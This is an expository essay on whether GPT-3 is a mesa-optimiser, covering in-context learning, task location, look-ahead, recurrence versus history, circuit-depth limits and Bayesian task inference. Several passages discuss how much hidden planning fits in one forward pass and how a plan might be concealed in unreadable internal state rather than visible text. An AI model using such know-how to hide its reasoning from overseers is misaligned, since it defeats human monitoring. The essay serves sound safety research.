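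Suppose there are two patterns, equally likely at the start. In one, the weather changes from one day to the next nine times in ten, and in the other only one time in ten. The system first gives a change a probability of 0.5, then raises this to 0.82 after seeing one change and to 0.89 after a second.

Demski thought such a system "starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm", but he saw nothing in it that had to be an optimiser. It has a very good model of the weather and no second agent inside. He added that, with enough patterns, learning a general way of adapting may become easier than learning each pattern separately, and that the result might then count as mesa-optimisation.

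Small transformers do shift from memorising to generalising. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), researchers trained two-layer models on sequences from 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, which are random processes in which the current state sets the odds of the next. They tested the models on both familiar and new chains, and found that the models could adapt to new ones once the number of chains in the training data passed a threshold. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in other tasks, including linear regression.

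The reason for the shift is less clear. *Learning to grok* (2024), a study of modular arithmetic, attributes it to limited storage, because a model with too many tasks to memorise has to work out the current one from its prompt. But *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) traces the switch in a small transformer to the relative speeds at which its sub-circuits learn, not to a shortage of capacity. Demski's guess that general adaptation becomes "easier" fits this result if easier means quicker to learn. Under either explanation, generalising here doesn't require search. A model can predict an unfamiliar Markov chain by counting how often each state has followed each other state.

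### Finding a task or learning one

The weighted sum above also lets us define *task location*. The weights already encode how to do each task $k$, and examples in the prompt only raise the probability of the right $k$. Learning a task would mean becoming able to do one that is not in the sum.

The idea comes from *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, a post by nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous writer who had long experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers had emphasised "few-shot learning", in which a prompt contains several solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, before the question. In a graph of one set of benchmark results, nostalgebraist noticed that the first example helped but further examples added little. If the model were learning as it went along, further examples should have kept helping. Another graph in OpenAI's paper, which nostalgebraist had missed at first,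 showed larger models gaining more from examples. Nostalgebraist found this more impressive but did not change their verdict.

The main example was arithmetic. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 fifty solved sums before each new one. If the model had already learned arithmetic from its training data, nostalgebraist argued, it should not need them. If it instead had a general ability to reason about abstract systems, it could work out from the examples what the symbols meant, and it should cope equally well with a "fake arithmetic" in which the plus sign meant something else. Such an ability would be remarkable in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had it. The most likely explanation was that GPT-3 had learned to add during training and used the prompt to recognise that it should add.

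Even so, nobody needs fifty examples to recognise addition. The last few could only rule out perverse alternatives, such as a system that agrees with addition 98 per cent of the time. Such a system would pass 49 random tests with probability 0.37 and 50 with probability 0.36, so the fiftieth example adds almost no evidence against it.

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist made the same point about translation. No one could learn French from a hundred pairs of sentences, so the model must have learned French in training, and the examples must indicate that the task is to translate. OpenAI's paper had left the matter open, with a footnote explaining that "meta-learning" covered both new learning and the recognition of patterns from training.

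One result in OpenAI's paper is harder to explain as task location. The researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each word in a sentence. To "farduddle", for instance, was to jump up and down really fast. GPT-3 succeeded in all six attempts, and nostalgebraist thought this more remarkable than most of the benchmarks and wondered why it got so little attention. Using a new word from its definition may be a familiar task, but GPT-3 had to get the meaning of "farduddle" from the prompt.

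Demski thought nostalgebraist was probably right about arithmetic but found the boundary very blurred. When GPT-3 writes a literary parody of Harry Potter, it relies heavily on what it learned in training, and it could not learn to do the same in an alien language with its weights frozen. Yet it performs well at something new after a minimal demonstration. Demski still leaned towards a real distinction between a general-purpose learning algorithm and a model that is only very good at conditional prediction, and he wanted to keep the term "mesa-learner" for the first. That definition is stricter than one that counts every model that improves within a text. He was not sure where GPT-3 belonged and had no idea about the bandit networks.

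Because he saw no sharp boundary between locating a task and learning one, he also expected models to keep moving along the spectrum towards learning as developers scaled them up. He thought this mattered for safety because training data tightly constrain what a model does when it only locates tasks, but much less when it learns on the fly. Shah found this reasonable and said he was unsure how else one could think about it.

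Another participant doubted that there was a real distinction, since human reasoning could also be described as a very good conditional model. The difference would then be one of degree. Research on small transformers gives this view some support. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the component that recognises which stored Markov chain produced a sequence can also generalise in some conditions.

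Demski's expectation about scale is hard to test because a larger model gets better both at the task and at guessing which task the prompt calls for. In a 2021 essay, nostalgebraist warned that people tend to credit the whole gain to improvement at the task. The essay also predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. Later models have proved that prediction wrong, but the warning does not depend on it.

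### Objections to looking ahead

Maxwell argued that a model might search through possible continuations, as a poet does when planning a rhyme. One objection, from nostalgebraist, was that text is too unpredictable for this to help. Predictions of text, like weather forecasts, quickly become less accurate as they reach further ahead. If a model gives each actual word a probability of 0.3 on average, its chance of guessing the next five words exactly is about one in 400.

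Chess has objectively good moves, whereas a language model has to predict what a particular author will write next. People write to tell readers something they could not have worked out from the beginning of the text. The model also cannot reliably identify the author, because a name at the top of a page is only more text and may be false. In Maxwell's post, an ellipsis follows "Cheddar is", but even "orange" could be the right next word if the author wanted to show how hard it is to rhyme.

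Maxwell answered that look-ahead can be inaccurate as long as it improves the probabilities for the next word, and that a rough idea of the topic beats random guessing. A byline that may be false still makes one author much more likely than another. Maxwell had also suggested that a network that looks a few words ahead might be close to one that looks much further, so a small advantage could lead to a larger ability. But Maxwell thought this more plausible for recurrent networks than for GPT-3's architecture, and nostalgebraist agreed that it probably did not apply to transformers.

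The other objection, from the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, is mathematical. GPT-3 learns to match the probability of the next word given the words before it, and that probability is already a sum over everything that could follow:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \sum_{\text{futures}} p(x_{t+1}, \text{future} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

A predictor that already has the preceding text gains nothing by generating possible continuations, because they supply no new evidence. As nostalgebraist put it, an optimal predictor should already have the future "priced in". In the cheese poem, the beam search preferred "marigold" only because it discarded most of the continuations of "orange". If it had kept them all, it would have recovered the original probabilities.

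Maxwell agreed that nothing could improve a perfect predictor, but a network in training is not perfect, and the question was which structures training would favour along the way. Krueger had also allowed that estimating the next word efficiently might sometimes involve something like beam search. But nostalgebraist saw no reason for a network to split its work into an ordinary predictor and a search on top of it, since the search would take many parameters and bring little benefit. Another commenter pointed out that many programs would improve prediction, yet gradient descent would never find them. Maxwell replied that whether it finds look-ahead depends on details of training that nobody can easily foresee, and that hoping it won't is a poor basis for safety.

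Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, later built a model close to the predictor Maxwell had proposed. It samples several continuations from an ordinary transformer and attends to them before predicting the next token. They accepted that any distribution over texts can be broken down into next-word probabilities, but pointed out that these may be hard to learn or compute. In some artificial languages, scoring a complete string is quick, but even approximating the next-symbol probabilities is intractable under standard assumptions. So a model of someone who plans must either plan too, which takes time, or store the results of planning, which takes space.

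They tested this on logic puzzles in which a string of bits is more probable if it violates fewer of a formula's conditions. The average loss over 50 formulas was 0.489 for an ordinary three-layer transformer, and 0.476 for both an ordinary five-layer transformer and a three-layer one with an added look-ahead layer. On some tasks, though, the benefit seemed to come from the extra computation rather than the sampled futures. The experiment supports Maxwell's premise that look-ahead can help an imperfect predictor, at least on problems that suit it. It does not test whether training alone would produce look-ahead, because the designers built it in.

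The commenter who had raised the choice between "a" and "an" took a middle view. They argued that GPT-3 does anticipate, but through concepts that span many words, such as a sentence turning into a question, a phrase being a familiar idiom, or a story heading for a bad ending. On this view, the model weighs several such possibilities in parallel and picks a word that suits the most likely one. The commenter asked whether that would make it a mesa-optimiser. Maxwell, who had at first described such concepts as learned rules of thumb, replied that mesa-optimisation is probably a matter of degree, since even attention might be said to optimise, in a trivial sense, when it selects among its inputs.

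### What would count as evidence

For Shah, evidence of search would have to concern the algorithm that the weights encode, since good behaviour in training does not reveal it.

To test for task location, nostalgebraist proposed comparing a model's scores on real arithmetic with its scores on various fake systems. A general reasoner should do about as well on the fake systems as on the real one, and at least far better than chance. Its scores should also depend on how simple each system is, not on how closely it resembles ordinary arithmetic. This last prediction is the most useful, since a model that relied on remembered sums would do best on the systems most like the real one. One commenter suggested using an unfamiliar symbol such as "@" to signal that the operation is not addition. Another noted that many people would fail such a test, so failure would not prove that a model cannot reason.

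To test for search, Maxwell suggested training a transformer on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The experimenter would choose maps on which always going to the nearest city gives a bad route, starting with easy ones. Problems with little structure would be best, because rules of thumb help least with them. Success would show that a transformer can learn to search when a task strongly rewards it, but not that training on ordinary text has the same effect.

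Maxwell's worry about planning in unexpected domains is harder to test. The defender of many-word concepts thought GPT-3 could probably show foresight in other domains, because knowledge of practically any subject helps to predict some text. For the same reason, it is hard to find a domain that a model trained on the web has not practised.

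## The case that recurrence is needed, and the reply that history can replace it

Even if searching would help a model predict text, GPT-3 may not have time to search. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whether it is completing "Happy birthday to" or writing the first digit of the product of two long numbers. A search usually takes longer the more possibilities it covers, and GPT-3 cannot delay a token until the search has finished.

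### Why memory favours search

Hubinger and colleagues argued that *statefulness*, a model's ability to store and recall information, makes mesa-optimisers more likely. A model that can store an intermediate result can continue the computation at the next step, so it has more time in total. Having to finish all computation before each output creates a bias towards fast algorithms, which makes mesa-optimisers less likely, and memory weakens that bias. Their simplest example was a recurrent network. They also mentioned a more extreme case, purely hypothetical in 2019, of a network that keeps its state between episodes.

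Experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, show how a network can use the extra time. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it with a model-free algorithm. The network played better if they repeated the opening position before it had to move, which gave its state more updates. FAR AI's *Pacing Outside the Box* describes a replication of this network and presents it as a mesa-optimiser for other researchers to study. The hidden state of such a network stores future moves, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These recurrent networks provide much better evidence of search than the bandit experiments did.

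Demski considered a related objection about learning. A learned learner keeps what it has learned in its activations, and in the DeepMind experiments the recurrent state carried those activations from one lever pull to the next. If nothing carries over between predictions, there seems to be much less room for such a learner.

### Recomputing the state from the history

Branwen replied that a history and a recurrent state are not really different. A recurrent network starts from a fixed state $h_0$ and updates it with each input, so one can write out any later state in terms of the inputs alone:

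$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) = f(f(h_{t-2}, x_{t-1}), x_t) = \dots = F_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Everything in the state was therefore already in the inputs, and the state usually contains less than they do, because its limited size means it has to discard some of what the network has read. Branwen concluded that a large and deep enough network can compute $F_t$ from the whole history.

In the bandit task, history can easily replace recurrence. A recurrent network must keep a running tally for each lever, whereas a network with access to all the previous pulls and payments can calculate the averages when needed. Attention is well suited to this because it takes weighted averages over earlier positions. Branwen added that a version of GPT-3 with a context window of one token could not adapt to anything, just as a recurrent network without its hidden state could not. On this view, a recurrent network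 adapts "horizontally", from token to token, and a transformer "vertically", from layer to layer. The remaining differences are practical. A recurrent network is probably faster to run and slower to train, and the two designs may need different numbers of layers or parameters to do the same amount of computation.

Demski reached a similar conclusion from GPT-3's results. He accepted that GPT-3 has to reconstruct at every step whatever it has learned from the text. But if it can achieve the same things this way as a recurrent network, he saw little reason to count its lack of recurrence against it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had listed recurrence among their conditions for a learned learner, but Demski thought it was only a hypothesis that recurrence is necessary.

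His argument works well for learned learners, since a model counts as one if its performance improves within a text. It works less well for mesa-optimisers, because whether a model is one depends on its internal algorithm. A recurrent network might reach an answer through a long search, while GPT-3 might reach the same answer with rules stored in its weights. Branwen's argument does concern the internal computation, but it assumes that the network is deep enough. After 2,000 tokens, $F_t$ consists of 2,000 nested applications of $f$, but GPT-3 has only 96 layers.

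### What a forward pass can reuse

It is not quite accurate to say that GPT-3 has no memory between tokens. At each position $i$ in the text and each layer $\ell$, a transformer computes a list of numbers $h_i^\ell$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, give a general formula for this step. For a model that reads from left to right, and with only one attention operation per layer, it becomes:

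$$h_i^{\ell+1} = g\left(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell}\, h_j^{\ell},\; h_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^\ell$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$, and $g$ stands for the rest of the layer. The numbers computed at position $j$ depend only on the tokens up to $j$, so they don't change as text is added, and software normally stores them instead of recomputing them. If the numbers at the word "she" encode which character the word refers to, that information is available to every later position through attention.

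The formula also shows that this memory is limited, because layer $\ell+1$ reads only the results of layer $\ell$. If the model first computes something in layer 60, later positions can use it from layer 61 upwards but not in their lower layers. They can use the result of layer 96 only through the token that the model outputs. Each time information passes to a later position, it also moves up a layer, so after 96 steps there are no layers left. This caps the *serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of computations in which each needs the result of the one before.

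In a recurrent network, by contrast, information can pass to the next token without moving up a layer. A single recurrent layer makes 2,000 successive updates when reading 2,000 tokens, and each update can depend on the one before. With 96 recurrent layers, the longest chain of updates has almost 2,100 steps. Doubling the length of the text would nearly double this number, but it would add no layers to GPT-3. Repeating a prompt would also add only tokens, so it would not help GPT-3 in the way that repeating the opening position helped the Sokoban network.

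Layers are a crude unit, because one layer can contain much more computation than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count simple operations instead, such as adding two numbers. (Shah is the same researcher who in 2020 dismissed the bandit experiments as evidence of search.) They measure the longest chain of such operations between one readable token and the next. For $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and activations of $D$ numbers, the depth grows in proportion to at most

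$$L(\log T + \log D) \quad \text{for a transformer,} \qquad (L + T)\log D \quad \text{for a recurrent network.}$$

The logarithms come from addition. A machine that can do many additions at once can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a numerical estimate for a standard transformer. With $d$ for the number of activations at each position and $S$ for the length of the text, the depth is roughly

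$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

GPT-3 has 12,288 activations at each position and processes up to 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives $96 \times (56 + 11 + 17) = 8{,}064$. This is slightly too high, because some of GPT-3's layers attend only to nearby tokens. For a text of one token, the formula gives 7,008, so processing 2,048 tokens instead of one adds only about 15 per cent to the depth.

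A recurrent network does not necessarily make good use of its greater depth, because researchers have long found it difficult to train such networks to carry information over many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest a trade-off between parallel processing and computational power. A transformer can process every position of a training text at the same time, which makes training on huge amounts of text practical, but any design that allows this probably has similar limits on what it can compute. This parallel processing gives GPT-3 little serial depth, but it also made a model of that size feasible.

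### A random choice that leaves no trace

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, objected to Branwen's claim with a game for two players. Player A secretly writes down a string $x$ of $n$ bits. Player B then announces a string $y$, and after that a string $z$, also of $n$ bits each. The rules include a *one-way function* $f$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A's reward is

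$$R_A = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \neq f(z) \\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{number of positions where } x \text{ and } z \text{ agree}}{n} & \text{if } y = f(z) \end{cases}$$

and B tries to keep it as low as possible. B's best strategy is to choose $z$ at random, compute $y = f(z)$, and announce first $y$ and then $z$. On average, A then matches half the bits and earns 0.5. B has to choose at random because, if B always used the same $z$, A could write down that string and earn 1.

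A recurrent network can play B's strategy by holding $z$ in its state while it announces $y$. A transformer works out every bit from the visible history, and once it has announced $y$, the history contains $y$ but not $z$. To continue, it would have to find a $z$ for which $f(z) = y$, which is infeasible because $f$ is a one-way function. With 256 bits there are about $10^{77}$ strings to try. Kosoy argued that history can replace recurrence for an agent with unlimited computing power, but not for a realistic one.

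She soon withdrew the objection because she had found a simple remedy, which is to mix random bits into the input. The transformer can then use those bits to choose $z$, and read them again from its history when it needs $z$ a second time. For a randomised recurrent network, the earlier formula becomes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t, r_t)$, where $r_t$ stands for fresh random bits. If the history includes every $r_t$, the state is again a function of the history. Branwen pointed out that recurrent networks are usually deterministic, in which case the random bits are unnecessary. The gap is therefore much smaller than the game first suggested. A transformer with enough layers can recompute any state that follows from its history, but it loses a random choice that the history does not record.

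The random bits can be public in Kosoy's game, because A has already written down $x$, but in other games they have to stay secret. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, studied tasks in which a model must choose a secret and answer questions about it consistently. If a model is hosting Hangman and the visible letters are "ca_", the secret could be "cat" or "car". If the player guesses "t", the right answer is yes for "cat" and no for "car". A model whose only input is the conversation gives the same answer, or the same probabilities of each answer, whichever word it chose earlier. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such model can both leave more than one secret possible and guarantee consistent answers.

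Their proof assumes that the same conversation could have arisen with either word, so the theorem does not apply to a model that always derives the same word from the opening message. Such a model would make the game predictable, but it could be perfectly consistent without any memory, because it could derive the word again at every turn. This fits what Kosoy and Branwen had agreed about deterministic networks.

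Baldelli and colleagues found that the models they tested did not behave like this. They had four open-weight chat models host 50 games each, copied the conversation after four turns, and asked for the secret word in one of the copies. In other copies, they asked whether the secret was this word or one of several others that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. The models could reason in private before each answer. They passed in 2 to 12 per cent of the games when the experimenters deleted this reasoning after every turn, and in 82 to 98 per cent when the experimenters kept it.

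Short private notes that the model rewrote at every turn worked about as well, with pass rates of 76 to 100 per cent. The notes were typically fewer than 100 tokens long. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve what was said in the conversation, did not help because the conversation never contained the secret. The successful remedies replaced the missing state by giving the model a private history, without changing the network's architecture.

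### Who controls the memory

Another participant in the 2020 discussion thought the main practical difference was that a recurrent network's own computation determines what goes into its memory, whereas GPT-3's history comes from outside. In pretraining, every token of that history comes from outside, because after each prediction the model receives the word the human author wrote, not its own guess. Pretraining therefore gives it no practice in writing notes for its own later use. When GPT-3 generates text, its output does enter the history, but anyone can read it there.

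The contrast is weaker for activations. The loss on a late token depends partly on the activations at earlier positions, so, as Sheffield and colleagues note, training constantly shapes a transformer's middle layers to produce representations that are useful later in the text. GPT-3 can therefore store useful information that isn't visible in the text. But it cannot change that stored information later, whereas a recurrent network can revise its state at every step.

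Demski also wondered whether a lack of recurrence might make learned learners less likely to be misaligned, or at least less dangerous, but he did not know what to make of the idea. One possible reason is that a plan that develops over hundreds of tokens is easier to conceal in a state the network can keep updating than in text that people can read. Recurrence would then matter for safety even if history could replace it for every useful task.

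### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Whether a transformer has enough layers to recompute a given state is a mathematical question, and researchers have answered much of it since 2020. They describe a computation as a *circuit*, a network of simple gates, whose depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) likens depth to the running time of a program on an idealised computer that can do any number of things in parallel. A *threshold gate* counts how many of its input bits are 1 and checks whether the count reaches, or stays below, some limit. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

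Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in this class. They assume that, for an input of $n$ tokens, the transformer's numbers have a precision of about $\log n$ bits. Such a number has only $c \log n$ bits for some constant $c$, and so at most $n^c$ possible values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of it by listing all the cases, which takes just three levels of gates. Each layer of the transformer requires this three times: to compare positions, to turn the comparisons into shares of attention, and to combine the results. It also requires two additions over all positions. If each addition has depth $d_\oplus$, a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

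$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

The length of the text does not appear in this expression. A longer text requires a wider circuit but not a deeper one.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that transformers can often imitate an automaton using far fewer layers than there are inputs. An *automaton* has a finite number of states and moves from one to another according to each input, so a recurrent network can imitate it with one update per input. For example, if someone presses a light switch many times, a recurrent network can track whether the light is on after each press. A transformer can count all the presses at once and check whether the total is odd, which takes a single layer. For a walk along a corridor with a wall at each end, where a step into the wall has no effect, two layers are enough.

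Other automata are harder. Suppose that five cups stand in a row, each with a different ball under it, and a text lists a series of swaps. To track the balls, a recurrent network has to remember only which of the 120 possible arrangements is the current one. A transformer with a fixed number of layers is believed to be unable to do this for lists of any length. Liu and colleagues show that such a transformer, if its width is reasonable, could do it only if TC⁰ were equal to NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Most experts expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. With four cups, however, a fixed number of layers is enough for a list of any length.

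Such limits are hard to establish without unproved assumptions. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) starts from the same bound on transformers and examines whether they can track what a student knows through a deep tree of prerequisites. The question remains open for general threshold circuits.

The result about five cups also has limited relevance to GPT-3, because the theorem concerns lists of swaps that grow without limit and GPT-3's context window is fixed. Any two successive rearrangements of the cups amount to a single rearrangement, so a transformer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one rearrangement remains. Each round halves the number of items, so eleven rounds are enough for 2,048 swaps, which is more than GPT-3 could read. Even if each round took several layers,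 GPT-3's 96 layers would probably suffice. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise caution that a transformer may easily solve the problems in their results when the inputs are short.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds such shortcuts. They trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including the one with five cups, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Since 16 layers cannot process 100 inputs one at a time, these networks must have found shortcuts. But training was unstable, and many runs did much worse than the best.

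The shortcuts were also fragile. In the light-switch task, half the training inputs were presses. When the experimenters changed this proportion, the transformers' accuracy fell, probably because they were counting the presses and had rarely seen such high or low totals. Their accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, made no errors in either test. It also learned the five-cup task reliably when the experimenters revealed only a small fraction of the correct states during training, while the transformers often failed.

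These experiments support Branwen's claim about what a transformer can compute, but they are evidence against the idea that recurrence makes no difference. A network that recomputes the state by a shortcut can match a recurrent network on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. Demski's test of whether GPT-3 achieves the same results would have to include inputs unlike those in its training data. The tasks also differ from pretraining because the training data usually included the correct state after every input, which ordinary text seldom provides.

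### How much search fits into one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve exactly for inputs of every length, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. Two of them, AI planning and *satisfiability*, are typical search problems. AI planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Satisfiability means determining whether any combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ combinations.

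This does not by itself show that recurrence would help. A recurrent network with a fixed-size state cannot store a long formula that it reads only once. On some tasks, access to the full history helps more than recurrence does. Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers that can evaluate any fixed-depth threshold circuit described in the input, and they contrast this with an earlier result that LSTMs cannot evaluate logical formulae.

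Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a more relevant comparison. They consider planning in a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent whose actions have uncertain results. An ordinary computer can solve this problem in a reasonable number of steps, but under widely believed conjectures no low-depth circuit can. They infer that one pass through a shallow network leaves little room for planning. The problem requires many steps in sequence, and a transformer can do only a limited number of these in one pass. But this result, too, concerns exact solutions to problems of unlimited size. A model that predicts text only needs good probabilities, and many of the plans it reads about are short.

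The limit on depth also constrains some search algorithms more than others. In a maze with 1,000 junctions, trying one path after another can take far more than 96 steps in a row. A parallel program could instead record which pairs of junctions are one step apart, then combine these records to find the pairs within two steps of each other, then four, eight and so on. After ten rounds, it would have found every pair within 1,024 steps. It would have to keep track of about a million pairs but would need very little serial depth.

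A search inside GPT-3 would therefore have to be broad and shallow. The internal beam search that Maxwell imagined would fit if it did not look far ahead. If looking one word further ahead took eight layers, GPT-3's 96 layers would let it look at most twelve words ahead, with no layers left for anything else. Gradient descent, which improves a single candidate step by step, could take at most 96 steps if each layer performed one.

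Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not require a search to be long. A network that generates five continuations, scores them against an internal objective and picks the best would count as a mesa-optimiser, and these theorems do not rule out GPT-3 doing that. They do make it implausible that GPT-3 works out a long and unfamiliar plan before it writes a word. To continue such a computation after the last layer, it would have to write its intermediate results into the text, as later models do in a chain of thought.

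## Whether prompting with examples teaches a model or only tells it which task to do

GPT-3 does better when its prompt contains examples. Nostalgebraist thinks the model mostly uses them to identify which familiar task to perform. The OpenAI researchers who built GPT-3 measured the effect of examples on dozens of tasks but could not say whether this view was right.

### What OpenAI measured

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the largest of which is GPT-3. They gave each model three kinds of prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt has an instruction and no examples, a *one-shot* prompt adds one solved example, and a *few-shot* prompt has as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot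 scores rose faster.

Brown and colleagues described two nested loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts the weights throughout pretraining, and the model acquires a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, the model uses those skills within a single text to adapt to a task or to recognise it. Pretraining gives some practice at this, because one document may repeat the same small task many times, as a page of exercises does. DeepMind's bandit experiments had the same two loops, but the experimenters set up the series of tasks deliberately.

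These are some of GPT-3's scores, as percentages of exactly correct answers. The few-shot prompts had 50 examples for arithmetic and 100 for the word puzzles.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted between letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
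| Restoring a word whose letters have been cycled | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums it was tested on. Brown and colleagues searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also suggested that it was calculating. But it must have learned most of its addition in pretraining, since it got three quarters of the two-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt.

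The results for the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, are better evidence for task location. It solved 15.4 per cent of the two-digit additions with no example, 73.0 per cent with one, but 55.5 per cent with fifty. A model learning to add from its prompt should have done better with fifty examples than with one, because fifty contain far more information about addition. The first example probably helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

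GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3 per cent with no examples to 68.0 with one and 71.2 with many. Solved questions about other subjects cannot supply the missing facts, so the examples must have helped in some other way, such as by showing the model which task to do.

Brown and colleagues designed the word puzzles to be unlike anything in the training data. GPT-3 could hardly do them from an instruction alone, and they concluded that it "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though they could not be certain. Their conclusion is reasonable, but GPT-3 may have failed without examples only because the instruction did not make the task clear. Brown and colleagues noted that people sometimes need an example to see what format a task requires. Examples were not always enough, since GPT-3 could not reverse words even after a hundred of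 them, though one is enough to explain the rule to a person. The model reads text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, which makes any operation on single letters awkward.

The test with invented words such as "farduddle" was much smaller. The paper shows six sentences. A person wrote the first as an example, and GPT-3 wrote the other five, which were all at least plausible. GPT-3 was told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and it supplied a past tense in "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". Five sentences are too few to measure how reliably it can do this, and the paper reports no score.

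Brown and colleagues thought that how much a model learns a task from the prompt, rather than recognising it from pretraining, might vary from task to task. They thought translation was clearly learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words and using invented words seemed the most likely to be learned from the prompt. They added that it is also not clear what people learn from scratch.

### Bayes' rule with two candidate tasks

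Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the idea of task location into a theory. They suppose that a hidden *concept* lies behind every training document and governs what follows what. Biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it does the same, and it weights each concept's prediction by how probable that concept is, as the system in Demski's weather example did with its patterns. Examples in the prompt change the weighting. If $O_1, \dots, O_n$ are the examples and the model treats them as roughly independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds between two candidate tasks, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

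$$\frac{p(\theta_1 \mid O_1, \dots, O_n)}{p(\theta_2 \mid O_1, \dots, O_n)} = \frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(O_i \mid \theta_1)}{p(O_i \mid \theta_2)}$$

Xie and colleagues use a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task is either to give a person's nationality or to give their occupation, and that occupation is at first four times as likely. Under the nationality task, the model gives the right nationality a probability of 0.6. Under the occupation task, that probability is still 0.05, because a biographer might write "German physicist". Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of nationality by 12.

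| Examples read | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.60 |

This looks like fast learning followed by a plateau, much like the curve that made nostalgebraist suspicious. The model's fixed knowledge of nationalities limits the last column to 0.6 however many examples the prompt contains, whereas a model that was learning the task could in principle go higher.

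Real prompts make the problem harder because they don't resemble pretraining documents. A biography almost never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each new example is unlikely under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that enough examples still identify the right concept, provided each example carries more information about the concept than these jumps destroy. Longer examples help because the jump occurs only once in each. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is one of those in pretraining, so it explains how task location could work but cannot show that models do nothing else. The same limitation applies to *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, in which Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) also modelled pretraining as a mixture of tasks and concluded that in-context learning is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it.

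Xie and colleagues also tested the theory on an artificial language with five concepts. After training on 1,000 documents, small transformers became more accurate as the prompt grew. Extra examples did not help when the training data had only one concept or random transitions between tokens, or when the prompts came from five new concepts. In this setting, the examples only helped the model identify a concept it had already learned.

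LSTMs, which are recurrent, did better than transformers. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples, an LSTM with 28 million parameters reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, against 84.7 per cent for a transformer with 115 million. Xie and colleagues suggested that this was because LSTMs happen to resemble the process that generated the data. So this kind of in-context learning did not require recurrence, although recurrence may have made it easier.

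### Examples with the wrong answers

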